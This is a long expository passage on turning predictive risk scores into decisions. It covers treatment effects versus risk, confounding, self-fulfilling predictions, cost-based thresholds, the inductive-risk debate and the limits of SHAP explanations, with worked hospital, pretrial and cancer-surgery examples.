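Someone who wants to lower a patient's risk might look in the model for the inputs that raise it. Danks and London explain in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* why this can mislead. A standard regression gives a non-zero coefficient to any input that is statistically associated with the target variable once the other inputs are taken into account. An input that is an effect of the target, rather than a cause, will typically get a non-zero coefficient too.

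Suppose a model predicts whether a patient has pneumonia partly from whether a doctor has prescribed antibiotics. The coefficient on antibiotics would probably be large and positive because doctors prescribe them to people with pneumonia, not because antibiotics cause it. Mistaking a predictor for a cause is easier when the input is less familiar. For example, patients who go home with an oxygen supply may have a high risk of readmission because their lungs are bad. Taking away the oxygen would remove a sign of that risk and make them worse.

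A model can also give no weight to an action that works. If every past patient got the same leaflet about their medicines, the leaflet can't help predict who is readmitted, even if it prevented many readmissions.

### When the records already include the treatment

Both rules require an estimate of what would happen without the action, which many models don't provide. According to Liu and colleagues, developers more commonly train a model on all past records, whatever help the people in them received. The model then estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome under the mix of decisions people made at the time.

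If the hospital in the follow-up example had followed up a random half of group B in the past, its records would show a readmission rate of 22.5%, halfway between 30% and 15%. If it had followed up all of them, the records would show 15%. A new manager who reads 15% as the untreated risk may decide that these patients are fairly safe and stop their follow-up. The hospital then gets 60 readmissions instead of 30 among the 200 patients. The model was accurate and had the right target variable, but the patients looked safe only because of the follow-up that the manager stopped.

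Kaiser Permanente partly avoided this problem because it built its risk model on records from 2010 to 2013, before its programme existed. But its hospitals were already running various care coordination schemes, which the new programme consolidated, so even those records describe patients who got some help. "Risk without follow-up" nearly always means risk under the organisation's earlier practices, so somebody needs to write down what those were.

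Old records can also make people look more dangerous than they are. Liu and colleagues cite Koepke and Robinson, who warned in 2018 of "zombie predictions" in criminal justice. If a court has since introduced services that help defendants stay out of trouble, a model trained on earlier defendants will overestimate the risk of the current ones.

One remedy is to predict the outcome twice, once without the action and once with it. Liu and colleagues point out that such a pair of predictions, unlike a model trained on a mix of people who did and didn't get the programme, stays valid when the number of people who get it changes. For the patient in group A, the screen would then show "60% without follow-up, 57% with follow-up", which is much closer to what the member of staff needs.

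### Predictions that change what happens

When people act on a prediction, they may change the predicted outcome. This makes it hard to judge a model by checking whether its predictions come true.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example. A medical centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and it reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre has taken the treatment away from the patients it was helping.

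An invented example shows why the centre might not notice. Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 25% without it. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive either way. Everyone got radiotherapy before the change. Afterwards, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls from 40% to 25%, so 15 more in every 100 of them die within six months. Yet the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better. A standard measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a better score than a randomly chosen non-survivor (ties count as half), and it improves from about 0.65 to 0.73.

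The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use scores in this way. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are intended to spare patients with poor prospects from treatment that seems futile. The paper shows that good predictive performance after the scores came into use would not rule out harm to patients, though it doesn't show that the scores have harmed anyone.

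A helpful model can appear to be failing. Suppose the hospital in the follow-up example starts giving follow-up to everyone in groups A and B. Group B's scores are still 30%, but only 15% of these patients now come back, so someone who checks calibration will find that the model overestimates their risk by a factor of two. They might retire the model, even though its scores are too high only because follow-up reduced the number of patients who came back.

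Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the old policy was to treat everyone or no one. If a model is calibrated both before and after people start using it, then its users are either treating the same patients as before or have changed treatment only for patients on whom it has no effect. Either way, the model has not changed outcomes. The researchers leave more complicated settings to future work. Calibration can also fail for worse reasons, such as a change in the patients.

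Predictions that influence the outcomes they predict are called *performative*. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite work by Perdomo and colleagues on what happens when developers deploy such a model, retrain it on the results and deploy it again. Sometimes the process settles down, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the hospital gives follow-up to everyone whose score is above 25%, and retrains the model every year on the previous year's patients:

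1. In the first year, group B's score is 30%. These patients get follow-up, and 15% come back.
2. In the second year, the retrained model gives them a score of 15%. They lose their follow-up, and 30% come back.
3. In the third year, their score is 30% again.

No score for group B can be right under this policy, because any score above 25% leads to a rate of 15% and any lower score leads to a rate of 30%.

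Suppose the hospital does the opposite and gives follow-up only to patients with scores below 25%, because it believes the others are beyond help. If group B's score is 30%, its patients get no follow-up and 30% are readmitted. If the score is 15%, they get follow-up and 15% are readmitted. Either score would turn out to be accurate, but the first leads to 60 readmissions a year and the second to 30.

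### Estimating the effect

Since nobody sees both outcomes for one person, researchers have to compare different people. Let *D* = 1 for those who received the action and *D* = 0 for those who didn't. The natural estimate of the effect is the difference between their recorded outcomes:

E[*Y* | *D* = 0, *X*] − E[*Y* | *D* = 1, *X*]

This equals the treatment effect only under certain assumptions.

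One assumption is *no unmeasured confounding*, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, whoever chose the people for treatment did not rely on anything else that affects the outcome. In the earlier example, group B consists of patients who live alone (45% risk) and patients who live with family (15%). If follow-up halves the risk for both, and the nurses give it only to the patients who live alone, then 22.5% of patients with follow-up come back, compared with 15% of those without it. If the records don't show who lives alone, the programme appears to raise the risk by 7.5 percentage points, even though it lowered the risk of the patients who got it by 22.5 points.

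A randomised trial avoids this because chance decides who gets the treatment. Without a trial, the assumption is often doubtful. A judge sees how a defendant behaves in court and a nurse hears how a patient sounds, but they might not write down what they notice.

How much damage this does depends on the case. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compares risk and effect targeting on several datasets, with increasing amounts of confounding. When the aim was to maximise total benefit, effect targeting did significantly better than risk targeting if there was no confounding, and at least as well if confounding was fairly severe. In another set of the paper's results, only one dataset showed a clear advantage for effect targeting, and that advantage disappeared as confounding grew. A hospital can therefore do better with a biased estimate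 of an action's effect than with an accurate estimate of risk, but it can't count on this.

Another assumption is *overlap*, which means that for every kind of person, the data must include some who got the action and some who didn't. A strict rule destroys overlap, because if everyone above a cutoff gets the programme and nobody below it does, there are no similar people to compare. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) deals with this problem in a pretrial risk tool from Dane County, Wisconsin, which uses a fixed formula to turn scores into a recommendation. Standard methods for finding a better formula need some randomness in the old one. The paper's method instead extrapolates cautiously from the data and limits the chance that the new rule leads to worse outcomes than the existing one. An organisation can more easily learn whether its cutoff is in the right place if it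 has sometimes let chance decide for people near the cutoff.

The last assumption is *no interference*, which means that treating one person doesn't affect another person's outcome. It fails if the follow-up nurses have a fixed number of hours, because each new patient on the programme means fewer calls for the rest. It can also fail when people influence each other. *Effective treatment allocation strategies under partial interference* (2025) examines insurance take-up in villages and finds a significantly greater overall effect when the treatment goes to people with few social connections. An analysis that assumed no interference could not have found this.

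Even when all the assumptions hold, effects are hard to measure precisely. Suppose the hospital runs a trial in which half of each group gets follow-up. In group B, follow-up truly lowers risk by 15 points, but with 100 patients receiving it and 100 not, the estimated reduction could easily be between 4 and 26 points. In group A, the true reduction is 3 points, but with 50 patients receiving follow-up and 50 not, the estimate could easily fall between a 22-point reduction and a 16-point increase. The hospital could learn from one year's records that group A has a high risk, but it would need many years to establish that follow-up lowers that risk by 3 points.

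Athey and colleagues had this problem with data on tens of thousands of students. Their flexible model exaggerated how much the effect of a reminder varied between students. They got better results by predicting each student's chance of renewing without a reminder, which is much easier to estimate, and then assuming that a reminder multiplies the odds of renewing by the same amount for everyone. When they used this simpler model to choose which half of the students to remind, they got about 75% of the gain from reminding everyone, compared with 68% for the flexible model.

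The simpler model predicts the largest drop in risk for people at medium risk. If a treatment halves the odds of a bad outcome, a 90% risk falls by about 8 percentage points, a 50% risk by 17 and a 4% risk by 2. Other treatments may follow a different pattern. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (2026) compares methods that work through baseline risk with methods that estimate the effect directly. Its simulated trials include treatments that become more effective as baseline risk rises, some that become less effective, and some that change the odds by a constant factor. A hospital usually doesn't know in advance which of these patterns a treatment follows.

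### Supervised release in Cook County

Cook County, Illinois, is an example of the choice between risk and effect, and of how hard that choice is to settle with ordinary records. Judges there can release a defendant before trial under electronic monitoring. For a time, the county used a table that recommended supervision when a defendant's scores for missing court and for new criminal activity passed set thresholds. These scores estimate what would happen if the defendant were released without supervision, so the table applied a risk rule.

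Monitoring may not help most where the risk is highest. Liu and colleagues note that closer surveillance can catch more technical violations of the release conditions and so make a defendant's record worse. The evidence on whether supervised release works is mixed.

Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, used the county's public data to estimate how much supervision reduced the chance of missing a court date. The average benefit was somewhat larger for defendants at higher risk, so a rule based on risk tends to select people who benefit more. But at similar levels of risk, the estimated benefit was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic defendants. A single risk threshold could therefore place some people under supervision who benefit relatively little and leave out others who would benefit more. Liu and colleagues, who also report the analysis, say the difference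 could have many causes, including different mixes of characteristics in each group.

The analysis can't support much more than that. It covers only defendants whom judges released, the data group risk scores into broad bands to protect privacy, and the records don't show how strict the supervision was. Zhou calls the work exploratory and says that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding is "likely untrue". Liu and colleagues also say the analysis isn't enough for firm policy recommendations.

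Zhou also looked for a better table of the same simple kind, one that would recommend strict supervision for no more than the current 18% or so of defendants. Estimating the effects still led to a rule based on risk, but with different cutoffs. The table with the lowest estimated cost recommended strict supervision only for people at the highest risk of missing court. Even on pessimistic assumptions about how judges would respond, the gap in supervision between white and nonwhite defendants was about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 5.7 under the existing table.

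The county's table only makes recommendations, and judges often depart from them. Zhou therefore separates the effect of a recommendation on the judge's decision from the effect of supervision on the defendant's behavior. However well supervision works, recommending it has no effect if judges ignore the recommendation. The hospital has the same problem if patients can refuse. If 60% of group B patients accept a place, and those who accept are typical of the group, then 100 offers prevent 9 readmissions instead of 15. If only 15% accept, the hospital would prevent more readmissions by offering the places to group A, provided everyone in group A accepted.

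### When a risk score is enough

Some decisions need only a forecast. In an example Liu and colleagues take from Kleinberg and colleagues (2015), someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because she already knows what an umbrella does and carrying one won't change the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs more than a forecast, because she is unsure how the drug will affect this patient.

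The hospital has umbrella problems too, such as deciding how many beds to keep free for returning patients. The forecast of 148 readmissions is enough for that decision, because keeping a bed free doesn't affect whether anyone comes back. For follow-up, the hospital needs to know the effect on each group because it has to choose who gets a place. If it had 1,000 places that cost nothing, it wouldn't need to know this, because follow-up helps all three groups.

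Risk is also a good guide when the effect rises with it. If follow-up cut everyone's risk by a quarter, it would lower a 60% risk by 15 points, a 30% risk by 7.5 and a 4% risk by 1, so the two rules would rank patients in the same order. A hospital with good evidence that a treatment works this way can use the risk score instead of estimating each patient's effect, which is difficult. It needs that evidence because the assumption can be wrong. Staff in New York could easily have assumed that reminders would help most the students least likely to renew, but picking students at random would have worked better than targeting that group.

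Barabas and colleagues (2018) have a broader objection to relying on risk scores in criminal justice. They argue that predicting who will reoffend does not in itself lower the risk or reveal the causes that a useful programme would have to address. This is a good argument against stopping at prediction, but a less persuasive one against predicting at all, since the New York researchers got their best results by building an estimate of the effect on top of a baseline prediction.

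The remaining argument for the risk rule is moral. An organisation may believe that help should go first to the people who are worst off, even if it would achieve more elsewhere. Liu and colleagues accept this as a legitimate aim but want organisations to state it openly so that others can debate it. *Comparing Targeting Strategies* finds that the advantage of effect targeting shrinks when the measure of welfare gives extra weight to people at high risk. In the follow-up example, the hospital would have to count each readmission in group A as more than five times as important as one in group B to prefer preventing 3 in group A to preventing 15 in group B. It might do better to look for a different programme for group A, because 57 of those 100 patients are readmitted even with this one.

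## Weighing outcomes and setting a threshold

Even if the hospital has established that follow-up lowers a group A patient's risk from 60% to 57%, it still can't tell whether to offer him a place. A reduction of three percentage points would be worth having if the programme were free, but probably not if it cost $100,000. The hospital also has to decide how bad a readmission is compared with the cost of preventing one, and no model can learn that from readmission records.

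The same prediction can justify some actions and not others. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts which patients in neurological intensive care will die in hospital. At the cutoff the researchers applied to outside data, nearly 70% of patients classed as "high risk" survived to discharge. A warning that is wrong this often may still justify checking on a patient more frequently, but it would not justify withdrawing life support, and the paper warns against using the cutoff for that.

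### The expected-value rule

Let *p*₀ be a patient's risk without follow-up and *p*₁ his risk with it. Let *V* be the value of avoiding a readmission and *C* the cost of a place, both in dollars. If the hospital does nothing, readmissions of patients like him will cost *p*₀*V* each on average. If it gives them places, the average cost is *p*₁*V* + *C*. Acting is better when

*p*₀*V* > *p*₁*V* + *C*

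which is the same as

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *V* > *C*

The part in brackets is the treatment effect, so the hospital should act when that effect times *V*, the value of avoiding the outcome, exceeds *C*, the cost of acting. The threshold for the effect is therefore *C*/*V*. This rule applies if the hospital cares about average results over many patients, and if *V* and *C* include everything that matters, such as any harm the action does.

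Suppose the hospital can now buy as many places as it likes for $500 each, and it values avoiding a readmission at $10,000. The threshold is then 500/10,000, or 5 percentage points.

| Group | Effect | Benefit per patient | Cost per patient | Net, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 patients) | 3 points | $300 | $500 | −$20,000 |
| B (200) | 15 points | $1,500 | $500 | +$200,000 |
| C (700) | 1 point | $100 | $500 | −$280,000 |

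Only group B passes, and the hospital nets $200,000. If a manager applied the 5% threshold to the risk score instead, groups A and B would both get places, and the hospital would net $180,000 because it would lose $20,000 on group A, the patients who look most in need of help.

If the hospital values avoiding a readmission at $20,000, the threshold falls to 2.5 points. Group A now qualifies, although the patients and the model are the same, and the programme nets $510,000. Mistakenly applying the threshold to risk also costs more. Group C's risk of 4% is above 2.5%, so all 1,000 patients would get places and the net benefit would be only $300,000.

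The hospital doesn't need an exact figure for *V*. Follow-up is worth its cost for group B if preventing a readmission is worth more than about $3,300, for group A above about $16,700, and for group C above $50,000. Two managers who put the value at $5,000 and $15,000 should therefore both offer places only to group B.

### Thresholds on risk

Most published thresholds apply to risk. They follow from the same rule if the action always works. In that case *p*₁ is zero, the treatment effect equals the baseline risk, and the hospital should act when *p*₀ is above *C*/*V*.

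Few treatments always work. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues (2001), in *When should an effective treatment be used?*, give a version for treatments that remove a known fraction of the risk. They start from the *number needed to treat*, which is how many patients must get the treatment to prevent one bad outcome. The hospital can afford to treat up to 20 patients per readmission prevented, because 20 places cost $10,000. The lowest risk worth treating is then

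1 / (20 × fraction of the risk removed)

Follow-up removes half the risk in group B, so the threshold for those patients is 10%, and they qualify with a risk of 30%. It removes only a twentieth of the risk in group A, which raises the threshold to 100%, so no patient in that group can qualify.

Doctors have used risk thresholds for decades. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two for a doctor who suspects a disease. Below the lower threshold, she should neither test nor treat the patient. Above the higher one, she should treat him without testing, and between the two she should order a test. In *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017), Felder and Mayrhofer say the established threshold accounts for doubt about whether the patient is ill but not for the chance that treatment fails, and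 they extend it to cover both.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through a real model, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They measure cost as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe harm, and put it at 95 if doctors miss a cancer, 15 if they catch it, and 5 if they operate on a harmless tumour. Catching a cancer therefore saves 80. If *p* is the chance of cancer, surgery is the better choice when

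*p* × 80 > (1 − *p*) × 5

which means when *p* is above 5/85, or about 6%. (The follow-up example gives 5% by the same method if follow-up always works. A needless place wastes $500, a useful one saves $10,000 less its $500 cost, and 500/(500 + 9,500) is 5%.)

A statistician might instead pick the cutoff that produces the fewest errors, which in their data was 31%. The paper's figures imply the following for 1,000 women, 410 of whom have cancer:

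| | Cutoff 6% | Cutoff 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 8 | 49 |
| Harmless tumours treated as cancer | 230 | 89 |
| Total errors | 238 | 138 |
| Women who die or suffer severe harm | 80 | 105 |

With the second cutoff, there are 100 fewer errors, but 25 more women die or are badly harmed. It would be the right choice if a missed cancer were no worse than an unnecessary operation, which hardly anyone believes. The figures for how much harm each type of error does are rough estimates, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the result.

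### Accuracy without known values

In the follow-up example, maximising accuracy would lead a developer to flag the wrong patients. If nobody gets follow-up, flagging groups A and B classifies 792 of the 1,000 patients correctly, and flagging nobody classifies 852 correctly. Flagging group A alone is the most accurate option, with 872 correct, but follow-up for that group isn't worth the money at $10,000 per readmission.

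*Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* argues that anyone who compares models by accuracy has chosen how much each type of error matters relative to the others, often without realising it.

Banks have the same problem. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, derive the threshold for a loan. Let α be the bank's profit if the customer repays, β its loss if he defaults, and γ what it could earn by using the money elsewhere. The bank should lend when the probability of repayment is above

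(β + γ) / (α + β)

If α is $1,000, β is $9,000 and γ is $200, the bank should lend only to applicants with more than a 92% chance of repaying. A yes-or-no model that aims for accuracy typically predicts "will repay" for anyone above 50%. That includes an applicant with an 88% chance, though lending to him would lose the bank $200 on average. If a higher interest rate raised the bank's profit to $2,000 without causing more defaults, the threshold would fall to 84% and this applicant would qualify. Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that a yes-or-no prediction is of little use to the bank, because a modeller who doesn't know α, β and γ can't set the right cutoff.

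In *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making*, Bontempi compares the effects of errors in estimated probabilities and errors in estimated costs. He sets up a choice between two actions with two possible states of the world, adds random errors to the estimates, and calculates how much the decision-maker loses. Errors in the costs increased the loss as much as errors in the probability, and sometimes more. In some cases, errors in the costs led to an expected loss three times the lowest achievable. He thinks researchers spend far too much effort on small gains in accuracy and far too little on estimating the costs of errors.

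This is a mathematical exercise, and the comparison partly reflects how he set it up. A probability can be off by at most 100 percentage points, while a cost estimate can be off by any amount. Mistakes about value also do no harm if they don't change the decision, as with the two managers who estimated the cost of a readmission at $5,000 and $15,000. But a hospital that estimated it at $60,000 when the true figure was $10,000 would give everyone a place and lose $100,000, and improving the readmission model wouldn't prevent this.

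### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science were arguing about who should weigh errors long before machine learning. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists can't avoid doing so, because part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. This is a value judgement, because how strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

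In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. He gives the example of a hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate a child needs to be surer of this than a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis by the vet's standard, she endangers the child, and if she rejects it by the doctor's standard, the monkey goes without a vaccine that was good enough for it. But she can give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each of them decide.

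Rudner had anticipated this. He said that to report a probability of 90% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 90%, which still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that Rudner's objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and perhaps a fatal one, though he thought it didn't make Rudner's view any more defensible.

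A calibrated model suits Jeffrey's proposal better than most of the science he had in mind. He conceded that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them, and that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to calculate one. A readmission model produces a probability, which the hospital can check against what happened to past patients. The hospital can then apply the 5-point threshold, the 2.5-point threshold or any other without asking the developer to change anything.

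Douglas (2000), however, points out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists risk errors long before they report a result, when they choose methods, decide which data are sound and interpret what they find. In animal studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, they must decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as significant. If they set a stricter standard, they will clear more harmful chemicals but condemn fewer harmless ones. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors. People who use the result later can't weigh these risks because they never see the choices. Douglas thinks values help determine how much evidence is enough, but she doesn't treat them as evidence about what is true.

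The readmission model involves choices like this. Suppose the records don't show whether some patients went back to a different hospital. If the developer counts them all as not readmitted, the scores will be too low and some patients won't get follow-up. If she leaves these patients out, the scores may be wrong in the other direction. A nurse who sees "30%" can't tell which method the developer used. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks some arguments for the claim that learning algorithms must contain values are too hasty, but he agrees that value judgements enter when people put the algorithms into practice.

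Douglas is right that reporting a probability doesn't remove every value judgement from the developer's work. Jeffrey's proposal is still worth following because it lets the user choose the cutoff, which is often the most consequential of these judgements. In the ovarian example, raising the cutoff from 6% to 31% led to 41 more missed cancers per 1,000 women. A developer can also report how much the scores change when she handles doubtful records differently, though she can't do this for every choice.

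### When the output is a flag

Jeffrey's reply doesn't apply to a model that outputs only a flag. When the screen shows "high risk", someone has already decided how much risk counts as high. The hospital's flag marks risks above 25% but doesn't show the risk itself, so the user can't apply a different threshold.

A cutoff implies a value for preventing the outcome. Assuming follow-up always worked, 25% would be the right cutoff for a $500 programme only if preventing a readmission were worth $2,000. A hospital that valued it at $10,000 but used this cutoff would be contradicting its own figures, and might never notice. Some cutoffs may have been chosen without considering costs at all. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* warns that guidelines often use round numbers because they are easy to remember, and that patients face extra risk when the best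 threshold lies elsewhere.

The weighing can also happen during training. The Prindle Institute (2021), an ethics centre, summarises work by the philosopher Karaca on models that sort cases into two classes. A developer can train such a model to treat all errors as equally bad or give some errors more weight, and in either case the developer makes the moral judgement. Karaca argues that developers should assess the risk of error by the values of the people who will use the model. That is sensible if the users share the same values. If they don't, as with the doctor and the vet, the developer has to give them a probability or build two models.

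Wynants and colleagues accept that risk groups with a recommended action attached can help emergency staff, who have little time to deliberate. A hospital can get this benefit without losing the probability by displaying both the risk group and the probability, along with the harms weighed in setting the cutoff.

### Who should set the threshold?

The developer is usually badly placed to set the threshold. She may be the only person who knows how the model behaves, but she often works for another company and doesn't know what a place on the programme costs or how long the waiting list is. Wynants and colleagues argue that the threshold isn't part of the model, and that developers should report performance at several thresholds. Even expert bodies disagree about thresholds. In 2013, American heart associations lowered the accepted risk threshold for treatment to prevent cardiovascular disease,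 and a government task force later raised it.

Scantamburlo and colleagues divide the work between a "prediction-modeler" and a "decision-maker". The decision-maker specifies the target variable. The modeller supplies the model, evidence of how well it performs and, if its scores aren't probabilities, a way to convert them into probabilities. The decision-maker then sets the threshold and is responsible for the consequences. If she wants the decisions to be fair between groups, she must name the groups, and the modeller must report calibration and the spread of risk for each of them. She needs these figures because decisions that are fair by some measure at one threshold may not be fair by that measure at another.

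The division is less clear in practice. In a later summary of the paper, Scantamburlo and colleagues note that credit agencies may build banks' preferences into their models, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for what. A modeller who sees that a bank is using her scores badly presumably also has some duty to speak up.

An institution can set one threshold for everyone, so that a patient's chance of getting a place doesn't depend on which nurse is on duty. It can also take account of consequences that no single member of staff sees. But it may consider only the consequences for itself. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), health insurers have begun to automate decisions about whether to authorise care, and patients and clinicians have sued over what they regard as unjust denials by opaque algorithms. An insurer pays for care it approves unnecessarily,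 while the patient suffers most of the harm when it wrongly refuses, so even an honest insurer has an incentive to set the threshold for approval too high.

For some decisions, the patient should make the final choice. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, argue that thresholds built into diagnostic AI are ethically problematic, because patients differ in how they feel about false alarms and missed disease. One woman with a 5% chance of ovarian cancer may want surgery at once, while another would rather wait. Wynants and colleagues add that doctors and patients tend to differ on how bad an outcome is, and they think the patients' views matter more. They suggest asking how many unnecessary operations a person would accept to find one cancer, which people can answer without a formula. Someone who says 16 has chosen a threshold of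 1/17, or about 6%, and someone who says 99 has chosen 1%.

A patient's own values are a good basis for the threshold when she bears the consequences of both kinds of error, as with surgery. Her values aren't enough to decide who gets a place on a follow-up programme, because the hospital pays for it and other patients may want the same place. In that case, the institution should set the threshold and publish the values behind it. Front-line staff should be able to depart from the threshold when they have relevant information that the model didn't use, but if each of them chose their own, similar patients would be treated differently. Seeing a score may also change how much weight staff give to risk.

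### Values without a common scale

The expected-value rule requires *V* and *C* to be in the same units. Dollars work fairly well for the follow-up programme, although the $10,000 has to cover a patient's fear and discomfort as well as the hospital's bill. The ovarian example doesn't use money, but it counts a death and a severe complication as equally bad, and most patients would not. Bontempi notes that the harm of failing to detect a heart attack depends on ethical, religious and personal considerations, which makes it very hard to quantify.

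Setting a threshold is even harder for pretrial detention, where a judge takes away a defendant's liberty to protect other people. There is no accepted answer to how many months of liberty should be given up to prevent one crime, but any cutoff implies one. Suppose a court detains everyone with at least a 20% risk of committing a violent crime, and detention always prevents the crime. Of every five defendants at exactly 20%, one would have committed a violent crime, so the court jails five people to prevent one crime. With a 5% cutoff, it would jail 20 people at exactly 5% to prevent one.

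One response is that courts make this trade anyway, so they should state the rate openly and apply it consistently. But a rate calculated from a court's decisions may not be one that anybody believes in or could defend. Many people also think liberty is a right that limits what the state may do to the four harmless defendants, even if detaining them would do more good than harm overall. Unlike the woman deciding about surgery, who accepts a risk for her own benefit, these four would lose their freedom for the benefit of strangers.

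A court that takes this view can treat liberty as a constraint. It might rule out detention for minor charges, whatever the score, and weigh risks only in the remaining cases. Scantamburlo and colleagues treat fairness in the same way, looking for the most beneficial decision rule among those that meet a fairness condition. Setting a constraint still requires judgement, because someone has to decide which charges are minor.

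An analyst can also report each outcome in its own units. She might tell a court that lowering the cutoff would detain 50 more people a year and prevent about four more violent crimes, and leave the comparison to officials who answer to the public. If one policy detains more people than another and prevents no more crimes, the officials can reject it without deciding how many detentions one prevented crime is worth.

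## Using an explanation of the model's output

Even with a sensible threshold, staff who see a score of 60% may want to know why it is so high. Software can attach an *explanation* to almost any score, such as a list of the inputs that contributed most to it. Experiments give only limited support to the common hope that explanations will help users notice when a model is wrong. People also ask "why?" about several different things, and most explanations address only one.

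### Three questions about one score

When the member of staff asks "Why 60%?", she might mean any of these:

- Why did the model give this patient this score?
- Why do patients like him come back to hospital?
- Why would it be right to offer him a place on the follow-up programme?

The answers can differ. The model may have given him a high score because of his five earlier admissions, while he may be likely to come back because his heart is failing. The hospital may have good reason to offer the place to someone else, because follow-up lowers his risk by only 3 points.

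Here is what three common kinds of explanation might look like for this patient, and how far each one helps.

| Explanation on the screen | Why this score? | Why do such patients come back? | Why offer him a place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature contribution:* "Five earlier admissions: +28 points" | Yes, compared with an average patient | No, though it may be a clue | No |
| *Similar cases:* "6 of 10 similar past patients came back" | Only if the model works by comparing cases | No, though their files may suggest causes | Only if some of them had follow-up and the comparison is fair |
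| *Counterfactual statement:* "With two earlier admissions, the score would be 30%" | Yes, for that one change | No | No, unless the change is the action itself and the model estimates its effect |

### How a feature contribution works

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a popular method for calculating contributions, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's score and the average score. Each input's share is the change in the score when that input is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the inputs.

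Suppose the hospital's model has only two inputs, earlier admissions and heart failure. The average score is 14.8% for all patients, 40% for those with five earlier admissions, 30% for those with heart failure, and 60% for those with both. If the number of admissions becomes known first, the score rises from 14.8% to 40%, or 25.2 points. If it becomes known second, the score rises from 30% to 60%, or 30 points. The contribution of the five admissions is the average of the two:

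(25.2 + 30) / 2 = 27.6 points

By the same method, heart failure contributes 17.6 points. Together they make up the 45.2 points between the average score and this patient's 60%.

The member of staff can use this explanation to check the score. If she finds in the file that three of the five admissions belong to another patient with the same name, she has a reason to doubt the score. But "five earlier admissions: +27.6 points" doesn't mean that the admissions caused 27.6 points of the patient's risk, since the same illness may have caused both the old admissions and the next one. Staff also can't undo the admissions, and the admissions don't show that follow-up will help him. In the follow-up example, the programme helps patients in group B far more, although their scores are lower.

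The list can also leave out facts that matter for the decision. Whether a patient answers his phone might greatly affect how well a programme of phone calls works for him but hardly affect his risk without the programme, in which case it would contribute almost nothing to the score.

Even as an account of the score, the list is less solid than it looks. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?*, describe two weaknesses of SHAP that Kumar and colleagues identified in 2020. One is that adding an input closely related to another changes the contributions and can change their order. Suppose the developer adds the number of days each patient spent in hospital last year, and this happens to carry exactly the same information as the number of admissions. The patient's score is still 60%, but the contributions change:

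| Input | Contribution with two inputs | Contribution with three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Five earlier admissions | 27.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Days in hospital last year | – | 13.4 points |
| Heart failure | 17.6 points | 18.4 points |
| Total | 45.2 points | 45.2 points |

Heart failure is now at the top of the list, although nothing about the patient or his score has changed. (Versions of SHAP differ in how they treat inputs that aren't yet known. This calculation uses the average score of patients who share the known ones.)

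The other weakness is that contributions depend on the average used for comparison, which users may find hard to picture. If the software compared this patient with heart patients whose average score was 50%, the inputs' contributions would add up to only 10 points.

### Similar cases and counterfactual statements

Similar past cases can make a score more concrete. If six of ten similar patients came back, staff can open their files and see why. But someone has to decide what counts as similar, and ten patients are too few to confirm a risk of 60%. The patients' outcomes also depend on the care they received, and a comparison of those with and without follow-up may be confounded.

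A counterfactual statement describes a change in the inputs that would change the score. It is easy to confuse with a treatment effect, which also concerns what would have happened otherwise. A developer can check a statement about the score by editing the patient's record and running the model again, but the hospital has to learn what happens to real patients with and without follow-up to find its effect. Taking away a patient's oxygen supply, as in the earlier example, could lower his score while making him worse.

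People seem to like counterfactual statements. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. The counterfactual kind did significantly better than the other two on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants weren't medical experts, though, and none of these measures shows whether people would make better decisions.

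### Explaining an output and interpreting it

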